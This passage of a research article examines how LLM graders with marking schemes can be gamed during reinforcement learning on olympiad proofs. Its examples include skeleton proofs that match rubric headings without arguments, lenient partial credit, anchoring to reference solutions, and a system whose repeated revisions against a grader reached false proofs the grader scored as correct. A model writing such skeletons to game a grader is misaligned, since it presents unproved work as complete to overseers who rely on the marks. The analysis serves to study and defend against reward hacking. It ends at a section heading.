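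The prompt then weakens this rule by instructing the grader to give conservative partial credit for steps that are plausible but under-justified. "Hence the sequence is bounded" is plausible, and in fact true, so a grader could reasonably give it 1 of the 4 marks for boundedness. During training, GPT-OSS-20B is the grader that has to distinguish an assertion from an under-justified step.

Another prompt they tested goes further. When the grader finds a gap in the justification, it must describe the gap, assume the step's conclusion is true, and check whether the rest of the argument holds. This is a sensible way to locate errors, but it favors the three-sentence answer, because everything after the gap is correct.

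Warning the grader about bluffing didn't obviously help. One of the five prompts included a warning that language models often bluff, and an instruction to treat obscure or non-existent theorems and steps wrongly called trivial as major mistakes. That prompt had the largest error in advantages, but the prompts differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that warnings do harm. ProofBench's ordinary prompt has the same rule about justified claims as the prompt chosen for training, but its error was 0.22 marks larger. The chosen prompt differs from it mainly in ordering the grader to follow the scheme, which would also make a fault in the scheme more likely to affect the reward.

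Zero-credit items and caps are weak in a different way, because they cover only the faults that the scheme's writer foresaw. The divisor scheme caps the mark at 5 for forgetting the pigeonhole step but has no cap for asserting that the sequence is bounded. Even a cap for the right fault may not lower the mark. In QED-Nano's geometry scheme, a proof that assumes the central claim can get at most 3, but the steps after that claim are worth only 3 anyway.

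The grader also has to notice gaps in a proof. Ma and colleagues found that their best grader sometimes mistook a fatal gap for a minor omission. On a problem from the 2024 Asia Pacific olympiad, DeepSeek-R1's proof relied on the claim that a certain expression is never negative. The claim has direct counterexamples, so the whole proof fails. The grader treated the claim as true but unjustified and gave partial credit.

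Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested graders on such mistakes more systematically. They took correct solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems and planted errors that should lose specific marks, such as imprecise notation and unjustified uses of lemmas. Human experts marked the 48 resulting solutions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large differences count more than small ones. The human experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. None of the 14 models reached 0.70, even when given the reference solution and the marking scheme.

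The table shows four of the graders, each given the scheme and the reference solution. The last two columns are for a method in which the model writes an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judges how fair those arguments are.

| Grader | Agreement with experts | Average marks too many | Agreement, arguing for each mark | Average marks too many, arguing for each mark |
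|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | −0.69 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.35 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | +1.73 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.20 | +2.24 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

Three of the four graders gave well over a mark too many when they marked in the ordinary way. Gemini's result is the most relevant to QED-Nano, because Gemini 3 Pro supplied the trusted marks for the final choice of grader. If it tends to miss planted gaps, a training grader that misses the same gaps would have looked accurate. But the figures combine all the planted errors, so they don't show how often a grader accepted an unproved lemma. The test was also small, with 48 solutions to six problems.

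Arguing for each mark removed most of the generosity, but it takes many model calls per proof, and a QED-Nano training batch has 1,024 proofs. Small graders may not be able to use the written safeguards at all. Ospanov and colleagues found that some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed more closely with the experts when they were not given the marking scheme and reference solution. These models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up.

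These are faults in schemes and in grading, not observed cases of farming partial credit. Qu and colleagues trained a policy, but their check for reward hacking compared a human reader's judgments with Gemini 3 Pro's marks on benchmark problems, not with the marks GPT-OSS-20B gave during training with schemes like these. Gemini occasionally graded a little more leniently than the human, and the two differed substantially on one problem, a 2025 IMO question where the human judged a long computation incorrect because of an algebraic error and too many gaps. Qu and colleagues did not consider this deliberate reward hacking, since other models often tried a similar approach to the same problem.

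## Marks for text that only has the shape of a solution

A skeleton has the headings, lemmas and conclusion of a solution but lacks the essential argument. In the divisor example, the scheme was at fault because it gave a mark for a bare statement. But a skeleton can earn marks even when every checkpoint requires a proof, because the grader may take a matching heading or the name of the right theorem as a sign that the proof is there. The evidence for this comes from static tests of graders and from systems that revise a proof using a grader's feedback, not from training models to write proofs.

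### Two headings with no argument under them

The ProofBench scheme for the USAMO polynomial problem splits its 7 marks into 1, 2, 2 and 2. Here is a skeleton that follows its four checkpoints, written for illustration:

> Step 1, reduction. Suppose all the roots of P are real. Pick any k + 1 of them and keep only their factors. Any polynomial that divides this smaller one also divides P, so we may assume n = k + 1.
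>
> Step 2, pigeonhole. Write P(x) = (x + r₁)…(x + rₙ), and let Pᵢ be P without the factor x + rᵢ. Each Pᵢ has a zero coefficient that is neither its first nor its last. That leaves n − 2 positions for n polynomials, so two of them, say P₁ and P₂, have a zero in the same position.
>
> Step 3, consecutive zeros. Let Q be the product of the factors that P₁ and P₂ share. Comparing coefficients shows that Q has two neighbouring zero coefficients.
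>
> Step 4, lemma. By Rolle's theorem, a polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients cannot have all its roots real and distinct.
>
> Conclusion. The roots of Q are real and distinct, which is a contradiction. Hence P has a non-real root.

Every step is true and in the right order, but only steps 1 and 2 contain arguments. Step 3 leaves out the two equations that force the coefficients to be zero and does not use the fact that r₁ and r₂ differ. Step 4 cites the right theorem without explaining that repeated differentiation produces a double root at 0. The text deserves 3 marks, the same as an attempt that stops after the pigeonhole step.

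| Part | Careful grader | Lenient grader | Careless grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pigeonhole | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Consecutive zeros | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lemma | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mark | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The lenient grader treats steps 3 and 4 as plausible but under-justified and gives each a mark, as ProofBench's grading prompt allows. The careless grader matches the headings to the checkpoints.

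The scheme's cap at 3 may not lower the score, because it applies to a proof that stops after the pigeonhole step, and this one goes on to a conclusion. The grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* allows deductions only when the underlying issue occurs in the proof, so a grader who reads the scheme literally could decide that the cap doesn't apply. The cap at 5 for a flawed lemma doesn't change a total of 5. A lenient grader who noticed that the text never uses r₁ ≠ r₂ could deduct 1 mark, which would still leave 4.

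The policy loses no marks by adding steps 3 and 4, because the scheme has no penalty for asserting something without proof. If the grader gives the skeleton 3 marks nine times out of ten and 5 marks once, the skeleton averages 3.2. An honest attempt, which stops after step 2 and leaves the gap explicit, gets 3. In a group of 16 with twelve honest attempts at 3 marks and four skeletons at 5, the mean is 3.5, so each skeleton has an advantage of +1.5 and each honest attempt −0.5. The update then makes the policy more likely to hide the gap and less likely to leave it explicit.

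### Where ProofGrader goes wrong

ProofGrader, the best grader from Ma and colleagues, takes the median of five o3 runs. On ProofBench, it gave at least 2 marks too many to 10.8% of the proofs and at least 2 too few to 12.2%. These errors nearly cancel, so its average mark was only 0.008 above the experts' average. The average difference is therefore a poor guide to how a grader treats text that only has the shape of a solution, because a policy can learn to write the kind of text that gets too many marks.

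To investigate the grading errors, Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs differed from the expert mark by 2 or more. They describe three ways ProofGrader gave too much credit, with an example of each, but do not report how often each occurred.

A text can closely follow the structure of the marking scheme, with its sections, lemmas and final condition, even though its central claim is false. In its solution to Problem 2 of the 2025 Asia Pacific olympiad (APMO), o3 did several correct manipulations, then rewrote a key condition incorrectly and wrongly concluded from it that a whole range of pairs (a, b) always satisfies the constraint. The text still looked complete, with a condition, a range of values and a conclusion where a grader would expect them.

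ProofGrader also treated fatal errors as missing explanations, as when DeepSeek-R1 relied on a false inequality in Problem 3 of the 2024 APMO. For a simpler example, suppose a proof reduces a problem to showing that s² − 3st + t² is never negative. The expression resembles s² − 2st + t², which is the square of s − t, but substituting s = t = 1 gives −1, which is enough to disprove the claim. A grader that assumes the inequality is true will deduct only a little for the missing proof, even though no proof exists and the reduction can't lead to a solution.

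The last pattern involves technical machinery, such as coordinates or custom transformations. ProofGrader tended to reward the overall structure and vocabulary without checking the conditions that make the method work. On Problem 5 of the 2023 APMO, Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument around a height function, which assigns numbers to things so that a proof can put them in order. The order has to be consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then C can't be above A. The proof needs this consistency and also needs the paths in its argument not to cross, but Gemini checked neither. Of the three, this is the closest to text that only has the shape of a solution, because the fault Ma and colleagues report is a missing verification rather than a false claim.

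ProofGrader gave some proofs too few marks for different reasons. R1 began its solution to Problem 2 of the 2023 APMO with incorrect equations, then started again and found a valid argument. A human would mark the final argument, but ProofGrader also penalised the false start. It sometimes penalised one mistake twice, by withholding the marks for several checkpoints and then applying a deduction for a major error. It also rejected long chains of reasoning over a trivial omission or a mislabelled point. Its marking of geometry was especially unstable, because each step often depends on many earlier ones. It ignored a serious error in one geometry proof and marked another down heavily for leaving out a routine angle equality.

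ProofGrader's mark differed from the expert's by more than 1 point on 28.9% of o3's proofs, 23.3% of Gemini's and apparently 16.9% of R1's (the paper labels both of the last two figures as Gemini's). Ma and colleagues suggest that o3 is biased when marking its own work. Another possible reason is that proofs with no merit are easier to mark, and o3 wrote the best proofs of the three models and R1 the worst.

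### The case for giving the grader a scheme

Despite these failures, Ma and colleagues found that o3 graded worse without the marking scheme and reference solution. Without them, it gave a higher mark in over 60% of cases. It raised marks for the weakest proofs and lowered them for the strongest, and the correlation between a proof's quality and the gap between the two marks was 0.699.

One example is o3's own proof for Problem B5 of the 2022 Putnam. When o3 graded it without the marking scheme and the reference solution, it called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With them, it gave the proof 1, because an inequality fails when some aᵢ is larger than 1 in absolute value. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs whose two marks differed most, all by at least 4. In 80% of them, sophisticated presentation hid fundamental logical errors. Without an outline of a correct solution, a grader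 can judge such a text by little except how convincing it sounds.

The difference was even larger for proofs by weak models. Ma and colleagues had experts mark proofs by two small models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 36 problems. About 70% of the proofs got zero, and the average mark was below 1. The table shows how far, on average, several graders' marks were from the experts'.

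| Grader | No scheme or reference solution | With both |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.76 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.65 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 2.46 |

QED-Nano also started from a version of Qwen3-4B, so a policy's early proofs may look much like these. DeepSeek-R1 must have given several marks to many worthless proofs when it graded without the marking scheme and the reference solution. It graded far more accurately with both, though a grader that gave every proof 0 would have been off by only about 0.85. GPT-4o did much worse than the all-zero grader, even with both.

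### When the scheme becomes a pattern to match

Ospanov and colleagues got a different result for generosity in their test on the 2025 USAMO, where the average mark across 14 graders was 1.48 too high with the scheme and the reference solution, and 0.51 too low without them. (One appendix reverses these directions, but the paper's tables and its definition of the measure agree with the figures given here.) The average size of the error was almost the same in both conditions, at 1.99 and 2.00 marks. The scheme still helped the graders rank the proofs, raising the average correlation with the expert marks from 0.39 to 0.50.

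The difference most likely comes from how the researchers obtained the proofs. Ma and colleagues collected proofs that models wrote from scratch, while Ospanov and colleagues used proofs with planted errors, which still followed the scheme's outline. Giving a grader the scheme helps it reject a polished proof that departs from it, but can also make the grader accept a faulty proof that follows the expected steps. Training on these marks would give a policy an incentive to write more of these faulty proofs.

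Ospanov and colleagues present six cases in which small graders did much worse with the scheme. The graders marked each proof 16 times in each condition, and the table shows the average marks.

| Grader | USAMO 2025 problem | Expert mark | Without scheme or reference | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 0 | 0.85 | 5.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0 | 2.23 | 6.94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 | 1 | 2.94 | 7.00 |
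| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 5.62 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.94 | 7.00 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 6 | 0 | 0.69 | 7.00 |

These cases were chosen because they had the largest gaps for each grader, so typical gaps are much smaller. For example, Kimi-K2.5's average error over all 48 proofs was 2.23 marks with the scheme and the reference solution, and 1.88 without them.

Still, a sound scheme can go wrong. Problem 6 is about cupcakes arranged in a circle. The solution has to define a graph that links people to segments of the circle, and then apply Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching every person with a different partner. The faulty proof linked people to single cupcakes instead, so applying the theorem established nothing useful. Grading with the scheme, GPT-5-mini correctly gave no marks for defining the graph. It then gave partial credit for applying Hall's theorem to that graph,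 even though it had flagged that the step relied on the wrong definition.

Ospanov and colleagues explain this by how a scheme divides the task. A grader with a scheme can judge each item separately, whereas a grader without one has to judge the proof as a whole, so an early error can invalidate everything after it. The items also describe the parts of a correct proof, so a wrong proof that uses the right tools in the right order will contain most of the expected words. And if the prompt asks how many of 3 available marks a proof deserves, a small model tends to start from 3 and take off a little.

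They say that larger models avoid this problem by carrying an early error through to the later items. But their example with Gemini 3 Pro shows the same fault. On a proof for Problem 6 that the experts gave 0, Gemini deducted marks for the wrong definition, then gave full marks to the two items that depended on it. Over 16 attempts, its most common mark for the proof was 6.

Marking a proof several times doesn't remove this kind of error. Gemini gave the same mark in all 16 attempts on 38 of the 48 proofs. Its most common mark was about as generous as a single attempt, at 1.38 marks too many compared with 1.35. Having the model argue for each possible mark worked better, and on this proof it correctly gave 0. In arguing for 0, the model could point out that a valid theorem applied to the wrong graph proves nothing, while in arguing for 6 it had to claim that the writer had implicitly corrected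 the mistake.

A scheme could state which items depend on earlier ones. On the cupcake problem, the marks for Hall's theorem would then require a correct graph. Ospanov and colleagues note that MathArena's schemes for the 2026 USAMO similarly include deductions that apply to the whole proof. Stating dependencies would prevent a proof from earning marks for steps that rely on a failed one, but it would not catch the skeleton for the polynomial problem, whose first two steps are correct. The grader would still have to notice that steps 3 and 4 contain no argument.

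Moshkov and colleagues tell a judge not to let "polish, confidence, or a correct final answer" replace checking the argument, and not to give credit for steps the writer may have intended but didn't write down. Before marking, the judge also has to list the milestones of a complete solution using only the problem, so that it can't fit them to the text it is marking. A bare outline can still match the milestones of the usual solution.

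The grading prompt that Qu and colleagues chose for QED-Nano ranks mathematical validity first among its priorities and the mapping to the marking scheme third. So the grader already had the right instruction, but it is unclear how reliably a small model follows it.

### Proofs revised on a grader's advice

None of the proofs in these tests came from a model trained against the grader. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting closer to training, in which a system writes a proof, has a model grade it, and revises it in response. The paper uses "cognitive well" for cases where the revisions converge on a wrong solution that the grader rates as basically correct, treating its fatal flaws as "minor slips". It cites results by Luong and colleagues for one such system on the 30 hardest problems in IMO-ProofBench. For 28 of them, the system produced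 a solution that its own grader gave 7 out of 7 in five separate checks. The benchmark's grader, which had a reference solution, marked most of these solutions completely wrong.

Dang and colleagues traced this to a logical loophole in the grader's prompt and say it suggests a form of reward hacking. No one updated the model's parameters, so the experiment was not reinforcement learning. The writer also saw the grader's comments, which a policy usually doesn't see in training. But the result shows that repeated revision against a grader can produce false proofs that pass several independent checks.

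They also argue against using a grader's marks to measure progress, because a model that can't solve the problem can't tell how many marks to deduct for a gap. A promising new idea can even lower the mark, because it gives the grader new difficulties to notice. This objection applies directly to partial credit from a grader without a marking scheme. A scheme partly answers it by showing the grader which steps remain.

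Their remedy is to extract the claims on which a proof depends and have fresh copies of the model try to prove each claim and its negation. The copies never see the surrounding text, so its polish can't influence them. To refute the inequality in DeepSeek-R1's 2024 APMO proof, a copy would only need to find one counterexample.

The same check would treat the polynomial skeleton differently, because its two unproved claims are true and a fresh copy might well prove both. That would help a system trying to finish the proof, but it would give the wrong signal as a reward, because the policy hasn't proved either claim. A grader that uses this check in training would still need to check whether the proof is in the policy's own text.

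## Valid proofs that differ from the reference solution

Graders also give some valid proofs too few marks. One cause is reference anchoring, where the grader marks a proof by its resemblance to the reference solution instead of its validity. This can happen because the marking scheme lists only the steps of the official solution, because the grading prompt demands those steps, or because the grader sees the reference solution and compares the proof with it. The evidence on all three comes from static tests, one of which used physics answers.

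### A geometry proof that fits neither chain

One of QED-Nano's training problems starts with a point O inside a triangle ABC. D, E and F are the feet of the perpendiculars from O to the sides BC, CA and AB. The perpendicular from A to the line EF and the perpendicular from B to the line FD meet at P, and H is the foot of the perpendicular from P to AB. The task is to prove that D, E, F and H lie on one circle.

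The main solution in the scheme shows that the lines AO and AP are mirror images in the bisector of the angle at A, and that the same holds for BO and BP at B. This makes O and P isogonal conjugates, so by the pedal circle theorem the feet of the perpendiculars from O and P to the sides lie on one circle.

The scheme has two parallel chains, and the grader takes the higher total:

| Chain A | Marks | Chain B | Marks |
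|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that A, F, O and E lie on a circle | 1 | Work out the angles that determine where P lies | 4 |
| Prove the mirror property at A | 2 | Use the position of P to prove directly that the four points lie on a circle | 3 |
| Extend it to B | 1 | | |
| Apply the pedal circle theorem | 3 | | |

The two chains share their central idea and differ mainly in how they finish, since the scheme describes the first step of chain B as equivalent to the mirror property. The model also writes the scheme before the policy has attempted the problem, so it has to predict what other approaches might look like.

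Here is a complete proof with coordinates, written for illustration:

> Put F at the origin and AB on the x-axis, so that A = (−a, 0), B = (b, 0) and O = (0, r). Let E = (e₁, e₂) and D = (d₁, d₂). The right angles at E and D give e₁² + e₂² = −ae₁ + re₂ and d₁² + d₂² = bd₁ + rd₂. The circle through D, E and F has an equation of the form x² + y² = ux + vy, and its other intersection with AB is (u, 0). Substituting E and D gives ue₁ + (v − r)e₂ = −ae₁ and ud₁ + (v − r)d₂ = bd₁. Let P = (p, q). Since AP is perpendicular to EF and BP to FD, pe₁ + qe₂ = −ae₁ and pd₁ + qd₂ = bd₁. So (p, q) and (u, v − r) solve the same two equations, which have only one solution because D, E and F are not on a line. Hence p = u, and H = (u, 0) lies on the circle.

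This proof deserves 7 marks. A grader that reads the scheme literally finds no angles and no mirror property. In chain A, the proof earns a mark for using the circle through A, F, O and E, and perhaps another for identifying the feet of the perpendiculars. In chain B, it earns the 3 marks for the last step and nothing for the first, so its total is 3. A grader that checks what each step does would see that the equations for P do the same job as the angles, and give all 7.

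Such proofs are probably not rare in training, because QED-Nano tends to solve geometry problems by heavy computation, and a coordinate proof is much closer to that style than either chain is.

### Marks for steps and marks for results

The experts complained that partial credit in Ma and colleagues' generated schemes follows the official solution, and gave Problem 1 of the 2024 USEMO as an example. Chen's official scheme gave partial marks according to the strength of the bound a contestant could justify, while the generated schemes divided the marks among the steps of the official solution.

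The choice between marking by bounds and marking by steps matters most for contestants who make partial progress by a different route from the official solution. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that some quantity is at most 100, and the official solution proves a lemma and then uses it in an estimate. One contestant proves by a different method that the quantity is at most 200, and another proves only the lemma. A scheme based on bounds gives marks to the first contestant and perhaps none to the second, while a scheme based on steps does the reverse.

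The experts said the model can't anticipate other strategies without explicit examples. They suggested prompting it to write items such as 4 marks for a certain bound, split between the steps that lead to it, with 2 marks for a weaker bound proved by any method. This works for problems about bounds, but many problems have no natural scale of weaker results. In the USAMO polynomial problem, it is hard to say what a weaker version of "P has a non-real root" would be.

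A scheme could also include an item for any correct alternative proof. The longer scheme-writing prompt, which Ma and colleagues rejected, allowed a catch-all checkpoint worth up to 7 marks, but only for an alternative proof that uses the same underlying idea. The prompt they chose uses parallel chains instead.

Some schemes have no parallel chains of marks for other methods. In QED-Nano's scheme for counting pairs of grid paths that never meet, every mark except the one for the answer belongs to a single method, which counts all 4,900 pairs and subtracts the 3,150 that meet. A solver can also count the non-meeting pairs directly, by recording the column in which each path steps up from each height. The paths never meet if and only if path A always leaves a row to the left of the column where path B entered it. Filling in a small table row by row then gives 560 pairs in which B takes its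 last upward step in column 5 and 1,190 in which it does so in column 6, or 1,750 in total. On a literal reading of the scheme, this complete solution earns only 1 mark out of 7, for the answer.

### Flexible and strict instructions

The grading prompt decides how literally the grader reads the scheme. Ma and colleagues compared three versions of their prompt, all with the marking scheme and the reference solution:

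- The flexible version calls the scheme advisory. If a proof uses a different but valid method, the grader should match its steps to checkpoints with the same logical role.
- The strict version requires the grader to follow the scheme. The paper describes it as penalising any deviation, though the printed prompt contains no such rule. It notes that other lines of reasoning can be valid but doesn't explain how to mark them.
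- The basic version gives little guidance on using either document.

The table shows each grader's average error in marks and its rank correlation with the experts' ordering of each problem's proofs.

| Grader | Error, flexible | Error, strict | Error, basic | Ranking, flexible | Ranking, strict | Ranking, basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.095 | 1.039 | 0.502 | 0.457 | 0.501 |
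| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.266 | 1.360 | 0.476 | 0.443 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | 1.231 | 1.424 | 0.529 | 0.475 | 0.469 |

The strongest grader, o3, had the smallest error with flexible instructions, while the two weaker graders had the smallest error with strict instructions. Ma and colleagues conclude that a strong model can match a different derivation to equivalent checkpoints, but weaker models need more prescriptive instructions.

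A simpler explanation for the errors is that the strict instructions lowered all three graders' average marks by 0.30 to 0.37. This helped o4-mini and Gemini, which had been giving 0.76 and 0.63 marks too many, but hurt o3, which had been right on average and now gave 0.30 too few. The ranking, which matters more in training, got worse for all three graders.

These averages cover all 435 proofs, so they can't show whether the strict graders took marks mainly from unusual proofs or from bad ones.

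### The prompt used to train QED-Nano

The strict prompt that Qu and colleagues chose for training had an error in advantages of 1.21 marks, against 1.43 for the flexible one. Most of the text is the same in both prompts, but a few rules differ:

| Situation | Flexible prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the scheme | Advisory | The grader must follow it |
| The proof uses a different valid method | Credit equivalent checkpoints | Credit equivalent checkpoints |
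| The proof reorders steps, uses other lemmas or takes a correct shortcut | No penalty for that alone | No rule |
| The proof omits a step in the scheme | No automatic penalty if the method doesn't need the step | Automatic penalty |

The strict prompt contradicts itself. The grader must credit a different method but also penalise the proof for leaving out a listed step, which a different method will nearly always do. The grader must also follow the scheme, yet the prompt's list of priorities still describes matching the scheme as advisory. For the geometry proof with coordinates, one grader could match its steps to the scheme and give 7, while another could take marks off because the mirror property is missing. The prompt doesn't specify the size of the penalty.

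The grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* has a milder version of the same mix. The grader must follow the scheme but should also match a valid alternative method to equivalent checkpoints.

Rigid instructions don't always improve the marks. The prompt with the warnings about bluffing did worst in the same test, and it is also the most rigid. It tells the grader that any proof should follow the steps in the scheme and makes no provision for other methods. Either the warnings or the rigidity could explain its error.

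The test may also have missed harm to unusual proofs, because it averages over all 438 solutions. Suppose four of them were valid proofs by a method the scheme didn't foresee, each for a different problem, and the strict prompt gave each one 4 marks too few. There were about 20 solutions per problem, so each mistake would lower that problem's mean by 0.2. The unusual proof's advantage would be wrong by 3.8 and the other 19 advantages by 0.2 each, which is 7.6 marks in total. Four such mistakes would add at most 4 × 7.6 ÷ 438, or about 0.07, to the average error. The strict prompt could therefore withhold most of the marks that every unusual proof deserved and still have a lower average error, because of its stricter marking of the other solutions.

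### Adding the reference solution

QED-Nano's grader doesn't see a reference solution, and Qu and colleagues found that adding one made the marks slightly worse. ProofBench allows a similar comparison, most fairly between the scheme-only prompt and the strict version of the prompt that includes both the scheme and the reference. The earlier finding that most graders do better with only the scheme doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because the scheme-only prompt also told the grader to follow the scheme exactly.

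| Grader | Test | Scheme only | Scheme and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | QED-Nano | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | QED-Nano | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | QED-Nano | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| o3 | ProofBench | 1.069 | 1.095 |
| o4-mini | ProofBench | 1.234 | 1.266 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ProofBench | 1.142 | 1.231 |

The QED-Nano figures measure errors in advantages, compared with Gemini 3 Pro's marks, and the ProofBench figures measure errors in marks, compared with human experts' marks. The reference solution increased the error in all six rows, by 0.02 to 0.09 marks. Each difference is small, and in ProofBench each is smaller than the margin of error on the figures.

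The extra error doesn't show that the graders were anchoring on the reference. If they had mainly been marking down proofs for differing from it, their average mark would have fallen, but on ProofBench it rose by 0.08 to 0.17 for the three graders. Some of the extra error therefore probably came from marking too generously. The marking scheme also already contains most of what the grader needs from the reference solution, so adding the solution may confuse a small model.

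*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that graders defer to a reference. Five recent models marked 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had written to physics questions from school exams and university textbooks. Three human markers had also marked these answers. Each model marked them with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a false solution in which another model had changed the result, for example by flipping a sign or making it ten times larger.

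The table gives the results for the average of the five models' marks. The error is a fraction of the marks available.

| What the markers saw | Average error | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | 0.127 | 0.849 |
| Correct solution | 0.083 | 0.885 |
| False solution | 0.316 | 0.772 |

All five models marked less accurately with a false solution than with none. Grok 4.1's error rose from 0.112 to 0.384. The models could evidently recognise many correct answers by themselves, but stopped doing so when the solution disagreed. On five questions worth several marks, every model gave 0 to an answer that the humans had marked fully correct. The prompt included an instruction to credit a different method if it was clearly correct.

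The ranking held up much better than the marks, but this is weak evidence that the scheme would work for training. Each question had only one answer, so the correlation is based on comparing answers to different questions, while a training update depends on comparing answers to the same question.

Even the correct solution didn't help the models recognise correct answers. On the 652 questions where the humans gave full marks, the average error was 0.079 without a solution and 0.084 with one. Yeadon and colleagues also looked at the cases where all five models agreed with each other and completely disagreed with the humans:

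| Unanimous mistake | No solution | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks for an answer that deserved 0 | 13 | 2 |
| 0 for an answer that deserved full marks | 9 | 12 |

Giving the models the correct solution removed most of the first kind of mistake and slightly increased the second, from 9 to 12. Some of the rejected answers were estimates, where many values are acceptable. Others differed by rounding, such as 9.361 yards where the book had 9.4, or explained a physical process in different words. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the solution gave the models a stricter template. The increase is too small to prove that, but it fits the finding that the solution barely affected the marks for correct answers.

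There are reasons not to apply these numbers directly to proofs. Most of the questions were worth 1 or 2 marks, and the models had to give a mark without first writing out their reasoning, whereas proof graders normally write theirs out. A false reference solution is a harsher test than a correct one that uses another method. For example, a coordinate proof reaches the same conclusion as an official geometry proof, so nothing in the reference contradicts it.

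Proof training can still include incorrect reference solutions. If a faulty forum solution got through QED-Nano's filter, its mistakes would end up in the marking scheme, and the grader could not trace them to their source.

### One group with both kinds of error

Reference anchoring does the most damage when a grader gives a valid but unusual proof too few marks and a flawed but familiar one too many. Suppose the grader gives 3 marks to the coordinate proof, one of 16 attempts at the geometry problem. Some of the other attempts follow chain A but assert the mirror property at A without proving it. The scheme caps these at 3 marks, but a grader that misses the cap could give them 5: 1 for the circle, 1 for extending the property to B and 3 for the pedal circle theorem. The remaining attempts get 0.

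The table shows the advantages for different numbers of these flawed attempts, first with the correct marks (7 for the coordinate proof and 3 for each flawed attempt) and then with the grader's marks (3 and 5).

| Number of flawed attempts | Coordinate proof, correct marks | Each flawed attempt, correct marks | Coordinate proof, grader's marks | Each flawed attempt, grader's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
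| 3 | +6.00 | +2.00 | +1.88 | +3.88 |
| 9 | +4.88 | +0.88 | 0 | +2.00 |
| 12 | +4.31 | +0.31 | −0.94 | +1.06 |

With three flawed attempts in the group, the update still makes the coordinate proof more likely, but it reinforces each flawed attempt about twice as strongly. As the policy shifts towards the flawed attempts, the mean rises. With nine flawed attempts, the only valid proof in the group has no effect on the update, and with twelve, the update makes it less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it changes neither the order of the advantages nor their signs.

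A grading error that depends on the proof method is worse than one that raises every attempt's score equally, because the method varies between attempts.

The reward scale also matters. If a pass needs 6 marks, the coordinate proof and the flawed attempts all fail, so the policy learns nothing from the group. This wastes a valid proof but doesn't reinforce a flawed one. Turning every mark from 1 to 5 into a 1 would give the coordinate proof and the flawed attempts the same advantage. On the full scale, the partial marks push the policy toward the flawed attempts.

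### Crediting any valid proof

Human examiners avoid much of this because they start from 7 points for any essentially complete solution, whatever its method. A training reward could work the same way by first checking whether a proof is complete and valid, and applying a marking scheme only if it isn't.

The static test by Mahdavi and colleagues gives some support for this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading without a scheme or a reference solution, had trouble mainly with partial credit, so graders may need the scheme mainly for incomplete proofs.

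The main objection is that a grader without a scheme is easier to fool, as when o3 gave a 7 to its own flawed Putnam proof. If the validity check accepted such a proof, the grader would never apply the scheme that could have caught the error. The validity check would therefore have to be strict, or several graders would have to agree.

Mahdavi and colleagues match each proof to the closest of many reference solutions. This keeps the benefit of a marking scheme, but it only helps if someone has already published a similar solution. A general rubric like DeepSeekMath-V2's doesn't favour the official method, but it gives no marks for partial progress by any method.

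### Will the policy use fewer methods?

If graders consistently undermark unusual proofs, the policy should gradually drop the methods that marking schemes don't list. This is a prediction from how the update works, and it could be wrong if graders match different methods to checkpoints well enough in practice, or if the policy is so much better at an unlisted method that it earns more marks that way even after the penalty.

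Qu and colleagues' results for QED-Nano don't fit the simplest version of the prediction. They trained the model with the strict prompt, but it didn't just copy official solutions. It proved one inequality with Lagrange multipliers, where the human solution uses a simpler inequality and induction. The human evaluator gave this proof 6 out of 7 marks, deducting one for an unrelated gap. On the USAMO problem about digits in base 2n, the model's proof was more computational than the official one and got all 7 marks.

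But the model may have narrowed in another way, toward heavy computation. Qu and colleagues write that QED-Nano, like most language models, relies on computation instead of finding the structure of a problem early, and that this probably reflects the kind of reasoning that current reinforcement learning rewards. They don't compare the methods the model used before and after reinforcement learning, so this reliance could also come from the DeepSeekMath-V2 proofs it had learned to imitate. They call for training that encourages models to search more widely for strategies instead of refining one line of computation.

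The training run did little to preserve multiple proof methods. It had no penalty for drifting from a reference model and only a tiny bonus for varied output. That bonus applies to individual tokens, so the policy can earn it by wording the same argument in different ways.

Qu and colleagues also suggest giving the policy hints during training, such as a plan taken from the reference solution or the marking scheme. This could help it with problems it can't yet solve, but it would also steer the policy towards the official method before the grader has given any marks.

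## What training against rubrics has been seen to do

Loose schemes and lenient graders let a policy earn marks for work it hasn't done. Researchers have to examine a trained policy's output to learn whether it does. Qu and colleagues examined a sample of QED-Nano's proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. Researchers who tracked rubric training on medical and scientific questions found a good deal of it.

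### The check on QED-Nano

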